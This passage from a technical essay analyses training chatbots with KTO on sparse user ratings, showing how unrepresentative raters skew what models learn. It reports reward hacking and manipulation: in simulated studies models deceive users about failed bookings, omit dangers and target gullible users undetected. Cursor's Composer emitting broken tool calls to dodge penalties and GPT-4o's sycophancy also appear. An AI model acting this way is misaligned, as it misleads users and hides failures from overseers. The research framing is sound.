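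Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that raising the reward of every answer to a prompt by the same amount changes neither the best possible model nor the predicted outcome of any comparison. It does change the values that KTO assigns if the reference point is fixed. They present this as a possible reason why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with GPT-4. This sensitivity can be a weakness with users' ratings, because an easy prompt can raise approval even when the answer is no better than the alternatives.

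In the earlier example, users gave code answers 45 thumbs-up and 5 thumbs-down, and law answers 140 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. Equalising the total weights requires $\lambda_D = 0.35$ and puts the threshold at 74% approval, so KTO pushes code answers (90% approval) up and law answers (70%) down. Since the model cannot answer a law question with code, it shifts probability from its usual law answers to other answers it rarely gives, and these may be worse.

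This does little harm when the rated answers are fresh samples from the model in training and all answers to a prompt get the same push, because the pushes cancel on average. Lowering every answer's probability by the same proportion leaves the probabilities unchanged once they are rescaled to add up to 1. Difficulty then adds noise but no systematic error. The pushes no longer cancel if an older model wrote the answers, if the model has moved away from its starting point during training, or if users are more likely to rate some answers to the prompt than others.

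Jung and colleagues identify the same problem in data from a deployed assistant. If the assistant is good at writing and poor at coding, most thumbs-up will come from writing prompts and most thumbs-down from coding prompts. They prove that training a model to tell approved answers from disapproved ones also limits the DPO loss, which helps explain why single ratings can work. But the proof assumes both kinds of answer come from the same distribution of prompts, so they propose reweighting the thumbs-down examples by prompt.

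Differences between people can cause similar problems. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model one user's style with KTO, labelling that user's past writing desirable and other users' writing undesirable. On all five writing tasks, the model's output shared fewer words with the user's real text than the output of a model given ordinary fine-tuning on that user's writing. For reviews, the overlap score was 0.298 with KTO and 0.319 with fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues think KTO penalised qualities all the writers shared, such as knowing how to write a review. With equal weights and equal amounts of desirable and undesirable data, the effects on shared qualities should cancel at the first training step, so the penalty probably develops later, as the two sets of updates become unequal.

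### How selection can make answers longer

Skewed ratings can also cause length drift when the most active raters have unusual tastes. In the following hypothetical case, 10% of users like long answers and dislike short ones, and the other 90% feel the opposite. The first group rates 5% of the answers it receives and the second group rates 0.2%. Overall, users rate 0.68% of answers, close to the 0.6% that Nam and colleagues found at Google. The table shows the result for every 10,000 answers of each kind:

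| | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Users satisfied | 10% | 90% |
| Thumbs-up | 50 | 18 |
| Thumbs-down | 18 | 50 |
| Approval among ratings | 74% | 26% |

The 50 thumbs-up for long answers come from the 1,000 shown to users who like them, and the 18 thumbs-down come from the 9,000 shown to everyone else. Short answers get 18 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down. With equal weights, KTO therefore makes long answers more likely and short answers less likely, although nine in ten users prefer short ones.

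If the assistant gives both kinds of answer equally often, it collects 68 thumbs-up and 68 thumbs-down, so the developer would see no imbalance to correct and the rule would allow equal weights. Other weights would not remove the bias toward long answers either. The push is proportional to $50\lambda_D - 18\lambda_U$ for long answers and $18\lambda_D - 50\lambda_U$ for short ones. The difference is $32(\lambda_D + \lambda_U)$, which is positive for any positive weights, so long answers would always gain on short ones, even if a large $\lambda_D$ pushed both kinds up or a large $\lambda_U$ pushed both down.

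Suppose long answers have 400 tokens and short ones 100, so the average is 250. Thumbs-up answers average 321 tokens and thumbs-down answers 179. By the condition for the first training step, KTO will lengthen answers. If every user had rated every answer, thumbs-up answers would have averaged 130 tokens and thumbs-down answers 370, and KTO would have shortened answers.

If training raises the share of long answers from 50% to 80%, the average length grows from 250 tokens to 340. The share of answers that satisfy users falls from 50% to 26%, but the share of ratings that are positive rises from 50% to 64%, so the change would look like an improvement if judged by ratings.

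For a minority of 10% to prevail in this way, its members must rate more than nine times as often as everyone else; in the example, they rate 25 times as often. A minority of 30% would need to rate only about 2.3 times as often. Answers would get shorter instead if the most frequent raters were a minority who preferred short ones. A developer therefore needs to know whether how often users rate is related to the length they prefer, and the total numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down do not show this.

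### When the majority is a majority of raters

Ethayarajh and colleagues present two theoretical results as possible reasons for KTO's success. Both look less reassuring when the raters are unrepresentative.

They prove that an example's influence on training fades to zero as its log-ratio moves far above or below the reference point. They suggest that a desirable answer with a very low log-ratio may be mislabeled, and that ignoring it keeps the model from learning noise. They acknowledge that KTO may also ignore examples that are hard to learn but important. In the example above, the 18 thumbs-up for short answers come from the group that makes up 90% of users. Once the 50 thumbs-down have made short answers much less likely, those 18 look like mistakes and influence training less and less.

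Ratings that arrive late can have the same problem. Suppose that tuning has raised the log-probability of each token in a 400-token answer by 0.1, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $z_0 = 0$. The answer's log-ratio is 40, so its factor $s(1-s)$ has fallen from 0.25 to 0.018. If the quieter users now started to click thumbs-down, each click would have about one fourteenth of the effect it would have had at the start. This fading affects thumbs-up and thumbs-down on the same answer equally, so it slows a correction but does not prevent one.

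The other result covers cases where a share $p$ of people, more than half, prefer answer A to answer B and the rest prefer B. With equal weights, a KTO update always makes A more likely relative to B. DPO also moves towards A, but its optimal model can still give B more often if the reference model strongly favoured B. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $p = 0.6$, the reference model would have to be more than 58 times as likely to give B as A.

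The proof uses the proportions in the data, so it applies to the majority of recorded judgments. In the length example, 50 of the 68 ratings of long answers are favourable, compared with only 18 of the 68 ratings of short ones. KTO therefore favours what most raters want over what most users want. DPO would have the same problem. If the same raters compared a long answer with a short one and 50 of the 68 chose the long one, DPO's best possible model with $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the odds of a long answer by about 27,000. Using comparisons cancels differences between prompts but does not correct for who is judging.

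Ethayarajh and colleagues recognise part of this risk, warning that developers may align a model to an unrepresentative group "without even fully recognizing it" and that favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness. They also note that cheap binary feedback makes it easier to hear from under-represented groups. In the length example, if the quieter 90% of users rated 0.6% of answers instead of 0.2%, their ratings would outnumber the enthusiasts' and KTO would favour short answers, even though they would still rate less often than the enthusiasts.

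## What happened when models were trained on user ratings

There is little published evidence of how training on user ratings affects real models. Meta tuned a chatbot on users' heart reactions, a group of researchers ran repeated rounds of KTO on simulated users, and OpenAI added thumbs ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. In each case the model learned to please raters in unwelcome ways. None of the three reported a large change in answer length or measured how the people who rated differed from those who didn't.

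### Love reactions at Meta

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a message to leave a heart, called a Love reaction, and do so on about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on these reactions and tested it on live users. The hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often left one as they ended a chat on a good note.

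Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more closely associated with whether new users came back. Users whose rate of hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are only correlations. An enthusiastic user may leave more hearts and return more often whatever the chatbot writes.

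They trained a reward model on a million messages to predict the probability that a message would get a heart. Each message came with up to ten turns of the conversation before it and was labeled 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't. Because hearts are rare, they over-sampled messages with hearts until these made up 10% of the data.

They then tuned a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, using this reward model alongside two others, for helpfulness and safety. For each prompt the model wrote four answers, and training reinforced the best-scoring one. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 throughout, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each of the three resulting models answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. The table gives the results from Han and colleagues:

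| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in answer length | – | +1% | −2% |

The aggressive setting raised hearts from about 1,000 per million prompts to about 1,280. The gain from the moderate setting is less certain because its p-value of 0.034 was calculated as if every prompt were independent. Han and colleagues randomly assigned users, not prompts, to models, and one user may have sent many prompts.

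The helpfulness score fell by 0.25, or 16%, at the aggressive setting. The absolute drop is more informative, because adding a constant to every Bradley-Terry score changes the percentage without changing any prediction. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a drop of 0.25 means annotators would prefer a typical baseline answer to a typical answer from the aggressive model about 56% of the time. The loss may be partly due to the extra objective, which cut the weight on helpfulness from 70% of the total to 54%.

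The most visible fault after tuning was that the aggressive model sometimes ended conversations for no reason and said goodbye repeatedly when a user typed gibberish. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have received a heart. Both models tuned on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

But goodbyes can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. If messages with "bye" were still twice as likely to get one, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase total hearts by about 2%, and the observed increase was 28%. Han and colleagues think the main cause was a more cheerful tone. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

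The reward model predicted user reactions well. Across ten earlier models, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts during live tests. But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. The problem was therefore more that users' clicks measured only part of what made an answer good than that the reward model misjudged what users would click on.

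The average length of the answers hardly changed. Han and colleagues had checked beforehand that the reward model's scores correlated only weakly with length (0.10). Training on sparse user ratings therefore doesn't always cause length drift, even when it changes other features of the answers. But they did not train a comparison model on a reward that correlated more strongly with length, so length may have stayed stable less because of their check than because users don't care about length when they leave hearts. Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions, for example if the model dropped follow-up questions but wrote longer messages of encouragement.

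### Counting silence as a dislike

Heart reactions are always positive, so Han and colleagues used messages that users had not reacted to as negative examples.

This changes what the reward model learns. Let $q$ again be the share of users whom an answer satisfies, and $e_1$ the probability that a satisfied user rates it. If dissatisfied users never leave a heart, the probability of the label 1 is

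$$\Pr(\text{heart}) = q\,e_1.$$

Suppose that a correct piece of code satisfies 95% of users, and 0.05% of those satisfied users leave a heart. A warm goodbye satisfies 60% of users, and 0.2% of those leave a heart. The code then gets a heart 0.0475% of the time and the goodbye 0.12% of the time, so the goodbye is about 2.5 times as likely to get one even though it satisfies fewer users.

Most of the zeros give little information about satisfaction. The training set had 900,000 messages without a heart. If 80% of them had satisfied the user, 720,000 satisfying answers had the same label as the bad ones. This would not change the ranking of answers if $e_1$ were constant, because $q\,e_1$ would then rise and fall with $q$. Over-sampling the hearts does not change the ranking either, because it multiplies the odds of a heart by the same factor, about 111, for every message.

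When only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings count, the error in the approval rate depends on how much more often satisfied users rate than dissatisfied ones. When silence counts as a dislike, the error depends on how often satisfied users click, so an answer loses reward because its readers are busy or because it comes in the middle of a task.

Training compared answers to the same prompt, so differences in ratings between topics largely cancel out. The damage comes from features of highly rated messages that a model can imitate in any answer. For example, users tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation, and a model can write any message as if the conversation were ending.

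The reward model also sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users rarely leave a heart when the chatbot declines a request. Filtering unsafe examples out of the reward model's training data helped only slightly, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward instead. For the goodbyes, they suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, but they did not test this.

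The topical clustering also affects how to interpret the reward model's accuracy. Given one message with a heart and one without, the model scored the message with the heart higher 85% of the time. Those pairs came from different conversations, so the model could often score them correctly by detecting that a friendly chat was ending, regardless of the quality of the answer.

In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues tested whether labels on single answers can teach a reward model to compare answers. They took Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons, kept one randomly chosen answer from each pair, and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. Accuracy on new comparisons was only 3% lower than with the usual paired training. However, as in the KTO experiment with discarded answers, the missing labels were determined at random rather than by users.

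The Meta study is good evidence that when users react can shape a model. It is weaker evidence about who reacts, because Han and colleagues did not report how many people left the hearts or how those people differed from other users. They also judged the tuned models by the same reaction they had trained them on, and did not report whether retention rose or whether users who left no heart were more satisfied.

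### Repeated KTO on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, studied what happens when a developer trains a model on ratings, releases it, collects new ratings and trains again. Using real people would have been costly and ethically difficult, so other language models simulated the users.

Williams and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already been trained to be safe. In each round, the model held a fresh set of conversations, and a simulated user scored every reply from 1 to 10. They treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They used this ranking because the simulated users were very bad at following instructions to rate only occasionally. They then trained the model with one pass of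 KTO and used the updated model for the next round.

The ranking makes the ratings more orderly than real clicks. It always yields as many thumbs-up as thumbs-down, so a reply can count as desirable merely because the others in its round scored lower. It also keeps only strong reactions.

The experiments covered four settings:

- **Therapy talk:** users described a problem such as gambling or drinking and wanted the assistant to approve of it. The assistant learned to encourage them.
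- **Booking assistance:** the booking tool always failed, and users disliked hearing about errors. The assistant learned to pretend that the booking had worked, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk users out of the trip.
- **Action advice:** users asked whether to try something harmful, and those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings. The assistant learned to leave out the dangers.
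- **Political questions:** users preferred answers that matched their ideology. The assistant learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues blame the feedback rather than KTO, and in early experiments they got similar results by simply fine-tuning on the best conversations.

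The researchers acknowledge that some of these settings are unrealistic. Booking tools do not always fail, and few people asking a therapist about their gambling want to hear that it is a good idea. They repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, most of whom gave high ratings to honest advice. Even when only 2% of users rated harmful replies highly, the assistant learned to give them to that 2% while behaving properly with nearly everyone else.

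The assistant could do this because it received notes on each user, and the notes described the 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It also learned to tell the two kinds of user apart in a follow-up with equal numbers of each, where the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue.

KTO can raise the probability of a reply for one kind of prompt and lower it for another. If the prompt shows who the user is, a small group's ratings can change the answers that group receives and leave the average almost untouched. This danger differs from the one in the earlier length example, where a minority of frequent raters changed everyone's answers. Standard tests may miss a change limited to a small group. When 2% of users rewarded harm, the trained assistant scored no differently from the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

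Another experiment made the two kinds of user harder to tell apart by having both begin with identical messages. The assistant had to work out during the conversation which kind it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded harm and in 20% of conversations with users who did not, so one group's ratings had affected the answers the other group received.

The ranking may also have given the 2% of users disproportionate influence, because the published algorithm ranks all the conversations in a round together. If every conversation with those users had reached the top sixteenth, they would have supplied 32% of the thumbs-up. Williams and colleagues did not report the actual share.

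### Filtering and safety data

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix public safety data into each round of KTO. Even when this data made up as much as 75% of the total, it had little effect on the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. It did improve scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the model had become safer.

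The second remedy used another model, GPT-4o mini, to veto harmful conversations before training. Three versions used a simple instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, respectively. A fourth kept vetoed conversations as thumbs-down examples instead of removing them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best.

In the booking setting, filtering changed the form of the deception. The assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, which the filter could catch, and instead steered users away from booking at all. The filter let many of these conversations through, even though it had explicit instructions that hiding an error was deceptive and had access to the failed tool calls, which users could not see.

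In therapy talk and political questions, by contrast, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned harmful habits from the borderline cases that remained, because users still rewarded those habits.

The study cannot show whether repeated KTO on user ratings lengthens answers, because it gives no results for answer length and its set-up discouraged long answers. The instructions for the simulated users in two of the settings included "long and repetitive responses are bad", and the therapy assistant had instructions to keep its replies neither too long nor too short. The study also lists a length penalty of 0.00002 in the simulated user's score. It does not give the unit, but if the penalty applied to each token, a 1,000-token reply would lose only 0.02 points.

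These experiments also do not test the effect of who chooses to rate, because every simulated user rated every reply. The harm came from what users rewarded, and it occurred even though the ratings were complete.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

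OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company said this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also included changes involving memory and more recent data. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

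Meta's weights show how the main signal can weaken even if nobody deliberately reduces it, since adding a new objective reduces the share of the others. OpenAI did not publish its weights, so it is unknown how much weight it gave to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations found no general problem, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

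Those user signals were not independent of the training. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. A model that has learned to attract thumbs-up should do well on thumbs ratings whether or not it serves people better. The Meta study had the same weakness.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI emphasized that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This fits the finding by Sharma and colleagues that users may approve of an answer before they have experienced its consequences.

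Neither statement mentions KTO or answer length, and neither suggests that the users who gave ratings were unrepresentative. OpenAI describes reinforcement learning in which several reward signals score the model's answers, so the episode is not evidence about KTO's loss.

Unrepresentative raters could still have contributed. Suppose 80% of the ratings for agreeable answers are positive, compared with 50% for candid answers. Biased taste could produce these ratings if 80% of all users like the agreeable answers and only 50% like the candid ones. Biased selection could produce the same ratings even if each kind of answer satisfies two thirds of users, provided that satisfied users are twice as likely as dissatisfied ones to rate an agreeable answer and half as likely to rate a candid one.

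Commentators have proposed both biased taste and selection as explanations. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, suggested that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer, which would be biased taste. The team at Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, raised selection. According to *Reinforcement learning for code generation and agent based development tools*, ZenML's summary of one of the team's discussions, they mentioned OpenAI's problem and observed that thumbs ratings are biased towards users who use the buttons.

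The episode shows that a large company can add thumbs ratings to a reward and release a worse model with users' apparent approval. It cannot show how much of the problem came from which users chose to rate. OpenAI has not published data that could answer this, such as how often users rated agreeable and candid answers. Usage data would help a little, because it covers everyone in a test and not only those who rate, but OpenAI did not report it separately.

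### How companies have used ratings since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users interested in giving direct feedback. These volunteers may notice faults that don't show up in aggregate numbers, but they too are a self-selected group. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) reported that the company was improving its measures of long-term usefulness and had "changed how we use feedback", but did not describe the change.

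*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, an undated post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training Cursor's coding model, Composer, on its users' reactions, with a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The reported measures come largely from what users do in the course of their work, so they can cover many users who would never click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

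Cursor's model Composer learned to exploit a gap in how its training examples were scored. The model often has to call a tool, for example to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded any example in which the call was invalid. Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. A real attempt at such a task usually earned a negative reward, which made attempts less likely. Broken calls earned no reward at all, so they became more common as attempts declined. Jackson and colleagues fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

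Here the model influenced which of its answers got a label, which the usual account of users deciding whether to click leaves out. The remedy was to count missing labels as negatives, the same rule that caused trouble at Meta. It worked for Composer because a broken call is known to be a failure, whereas a message without a heart usually is not. Whether a developer should discard missing labels or count them as negatives depends on why they are missing.

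Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward came from the edits it made. Some of these questions were useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many. The share of responses with an edit would have kept falling if Cursor had not noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

By 2026 Cursor was also using explicit ratings less directly. In the talk *Recursive Model Improvement*, Robinson (2026) explained that the company classifies users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and comments to find weaknesses for later models to address. It uses the findings to inform tests and training tasks, some of which have a checkable result, such as restoring a deleted feature until the software's tests pass. Users who complain often can still influence which weaknesses get attention, but once a task exists, its reward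 depends on whether the software works, not on how many people clicked a rating.

Other developers combine several measures. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a chat model between January 2024 and April 2025. The model's developers judged progress by live engagement, human comparisons and reward models. Engagement has its own bias towards heavy users, but human comparisons can show when a model attracts attention without giving better answers.

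*ToolRec* (2026) tested KTO on real users' clicks in a system that recommends queries to users of an on-device assistant. Over seven days in April and May 2026, it compared several versions, each with 2% of the traffic. Ordinary KTO drew fewer clicks than a version that first calibrated the users' signals, and fewer than one that applied fixed weights on the system side. Combining the two adjustments worked better than either alone. So uncorrected clicks were not the best training data, even for getting more clicks. The test does not show whether the recommendations also became more useful to people who seldom click.

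## Correcting for who rated

If developers knew the chance that each answer would receive a rating, they could correct the skew by weighting each rating by the inverse of that chance. They rarely know it, and they cannot work out from the ratings alone how it depends on satisfaction. A correction therefore needs outside information, such as ratings from a random sample or an assumption about how users behave.

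### Inverse weighting

The standard correction, inverse weighting, weights each rating by 1 divided by the probability that the user would leave one. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, satisfied users rated 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 10%, which produced 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. Each thumbs-up represents 100 satisfied users, so it gets a weight of 100, and each thumbs-down gets a weight of 10. The weighted totals are 800 satisfied and 200 dissatisfied, which gives the true satisfaction rate of 80%.

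For the general case, let $e_i$ be the rating probability of answer $i$, and let $S_i$ be 1 if the answer satisfied the user and 0 if it did not. The estimated share of satisfying answers is

$$\hat{q} = \frac{\sum_{i} S_i / e_i}{\sum_{i} 1 / e_i},$$

where both sums run over the rated answers only. An answer with a 1% chance of a rating enters the sums once in a hundred times and counts as 100 when it does, so on average it counts once. This fails for users who never rate. They never enter the sums, so no weight can represent them.

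The price is variance. The 8 thumbs-up carry 80% of the total weight, so a few clicks more or fewer make a large difference. If 5 satisfied users had clicked instead of 8, the estimate would have been 71%. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which for weights $w_i = 1/e_i$ is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{8 \times 100^2 + 20 \times 10^2} \approx 12.$$

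The 28 ratings therefore carry as much information as about 12 ratings from a random sample. This rule of thumb works best for quantities that differ little between satisfied and dissatisfied users, which may include answer length.

Developers can reduce the variance by capping large weights, but this brings back some of the bias. With a cap of 50, the effective sample size rises to 16 and the estimated satisfaction falls to 67%. A developer who wrongly believed that satisfied users rated 2% of the time would also give each thumbs-up a weight of 50 and get the same estimate. Saito notes that inverse weighting is unbiased only with the true probabilities, and that its variance can be high when some users are much more active than others.

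The correction may achieve little in practice, as an example from another field shows. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines the error from testing the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning only on problems the model solved. It weights each solved problem by the inverse of its chance of being solved, estimated from the number of steps. No weight exceeded 3.83, so variance was a minor concern, but the weighting removed only 23% of the error. Using a more flexible estimate of the probabilities removed 34%.

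### Inverse weights in KTO

KTO normally uses one weight for all desirable examples and another for all undesirable ones. For inverse weighting, a developer would instead give each rated answer its own weight,

$$\lambda_i = \frac{c}{e_i},$$

where the constant $c$ keeps the average weight near 1. Consider again one kind of answer that satisfies a share $q$ of users, with rating probabilities $e_1$ for satisfied users and $e_0$ for dissatisfied ones. The net push on the answer is then proportional to

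$$q\,e_1 \cdot \frac{1}{e_1} - (1-q)\,e_0 \cdot \frac{1}{e_0} = 2q - 1.$$

The rating probabilities cancel. KTO pushes the answer up if it satisfies more than half of all users, however rarely they click.

Individual weights can also correct a skew that varies between answers, which KTO's usual two weights cannot. In the earlier example, short and long answers both satisfied 80% of users, but dissatisfied users rated 10% of the short answers and only 4% of the long ones. Weighting the 20 thumbs-down on short answers by 10 and the 8 on long answers by 25 brings both totals to 200. The thumbs-up total 800 for both, so KTO no longer favours long answers.

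The weights would also reverse the result in the example where 10% of users liked long answers and rated 25 times as often as everyone else. Each rating from those users would get a weight of 20, and each rating from other users a weight of 500. Long answers would then have a weighted total of 1,000 thumbs-up and 9,000 thumbs-down, while short answers would have 9,000 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down. But after weighting, the 68 ratings for each kind of answer would be only about as informative as 22 equally weighted ratings.

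In that example, each person rates equally often whether satisfied or not, so the developer could estimate the weights from ordinary records by counting how many answers each user received and rated. The count would take a long time to become reliable for someone who rates one answer in 500. The weights also would not correct KTO's reference point, because KTO estimates it from the rated answers in each batch.

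There appears to be no published test of KTO that weights examples by inverse rating probabilities. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested a larger $\lambda_D$, but they used the same value for every desirable example.

The closest test concerns reward models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, studied signals such as copying an answer, which can show satisfaction but never dissatisfaction. They took three public datasets with known labels and simulated which satisfying answers users would copy. They then trained reward models on the copies and measured how much of the variation in the true labels each model explained:

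| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12% | 15% | 55% |
| Inverse weighting | 6% | 15% | 59% |
| ImplicitRM, their own method | 31% | 52% | 79% |

Inverse weighting made little difference on two datasets and made results worse on HelpSteer. One reason is that it still treated every uncopied answer as bad, so the result is weak evidence about data that include both thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

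ImplicitRM instead estimates the chance that a user who did not copy an answer was satisfied anyway. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of satisfying the user, and 60% of satisfied users copy such answers. If the user does not copy it, the chance that it satisfied them falls to 62%. If only 1% of satisfied users copy such answers, the chance stays at almost 80%, because nearly all satisfied users don't copy them either.

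The correction also improved language models tuned with the rewards. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.93 on HarmBench, a safety test, when tuned with ImplicitRM's rewards and 0.84 when tuned with uncorrected rewards. These tuning tests measured safety, not answer length. Wang and colleagues also varied the share of satisfying answers that drew a reaction, but the lowest share they tested was 10%, well above typical rates of thumbs ratings.

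### Why clicks cannot supply the probabilities

Suppose that only 500 of the 1,000 answers satisfied users, and that satisfied users rated 1.6% of the time and dissatisfied users 4%. The developer would again receive 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. The correct weights would then be 62.5 for each thumbs-up and 25 for each thumbs-down, giving an estimated satisfaction rate of 50% instead of 80%. The developer can't tell from the clicks alone which set of weights is correct.

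There are three unknowns, namely the satisfaction rate and the two rating probabilities, but only two counts. For any satisfaction rate $q$ that leaves both probabilities at or below 1, the probabilities

$$e_1 = \frac{8}{1000\,q}, \qquad e_0 = \frac{20}{1000\,(1-q)}$$

fit the data perfectly.

From rating records, developers can count how often users rate answers on each topic, but they cannot tell how rating depends on satisfaction, because they do not know whether users were satisfied with the answers they left unrated.

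ImplicitRM has the same difficulty. The chance of a copy is the chance that a user is satisfied multiplied by the chance that a satisfied user copies, and the data determine only the product. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if its estimates for silent users are correct, but data on copies alone cannot guarantee that those estimates are correct.

One response is to report a range. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a method that assumes each true probability lies within a chosen distance of its estimate, then trains for the worst case within those limits. The same idea works for the 28 clicks. If dissatisfied users are between two and five times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, true satisfaction lies between 44% and 67%. The developer still has to choose the limits, and allowing any ratio from 1 to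 10 widens the range to between 29% and 80%.

### Estimating satisfaction by topic

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan try to supply the missing information with assumptions about how people use feedback buttons. Their method groups prompts into topics by text similarity, estimates satisfaction within each topic, and averages the estimates according to each topic's share of traffic, so that a topic with many ratings does not count for too much.

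This cannot correct for dissatisfied users rating more often than satisfied users within a topic. For that, the method uses priors, which are starting assumptions about plausible values. One prior puts the probability that a satisfied user rates at around 7%, and the other makes dissatisfied users around 2.5 times as likely to rate. Both allow a fairly wide range, and the method makes no strong assumption about satisfaction itself.

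To test it, Morandi and Viswanathan took 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback and counted an answer as satisfying if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10, which 62.5% did. They hid these labels and simulated clicks. In each topic, satisfied users rated between 2% and 12% of answers, and dissatisfied users were more likely to rate by a factor that varied up to a set maximum. The table gives the error of each estimate in percentage points:

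| Maximum factor | Plain average of ratings | Inverse weighting by topic | Informed priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the error of the plain average as 25 to 43 points, but the detailed results include errors as low as 2.5 points. With a maximum factor of 10, four versions without the informed priors had errors of 22 to 33 points. The informed version had errors of 4 to 13 points across all settings. It was the least accurate method when satisfaction had no effect on rating, because its priors assumed that it did.

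A model could fit the clicks well and still give a wrong estimate. A basic version that left out the effect of satisfaction predicted the clicks almost as well as the informed version, but its estimate was off by 26 points. The informed version also represented its uncertainty more accurately. Its 95% intervals contained the true value in all 50 repeated simulations, although they were typically 40 points wide.

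The simulation favoured the informed priors. Satisfied users in the simulator had an average rating probability of 7%, exactly where the prior was centred. Users also rated about 17% of answers in the main test, far above the rates the researchers cite for real products. The grouping step discarded 49% of the answers because they did not fit any topic, so a real product would need another way to assess such answers.

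For a real product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest centring the priors on values calculated by assuming that about half of all answers satisfy users. Satisfied users' probability of rating is then twice the number of thumbs-up per answer, and the ratio of dissatisfied users' probability to satisfied users' is the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up. For 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down from 1,000 answers, the probability is 1.6% and the ratio is 2.5. Because these values imply 50% satisfaction, the assumption largely determines the estimate, even if true satisfaction is 80%.

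They argue that this is not circular because the priors are wide and a range of 30% to 70% for average satisfaction should cover any commercial product. But the commercial system they cite has a supposed true quality of 83%, which is outside that range.

The method corrects an estimate of average quality but does not train a language model. Its estimates could in principle supply weights for KTO, but the experiments did not include this.

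### Matching the prompts behind each kind of rating

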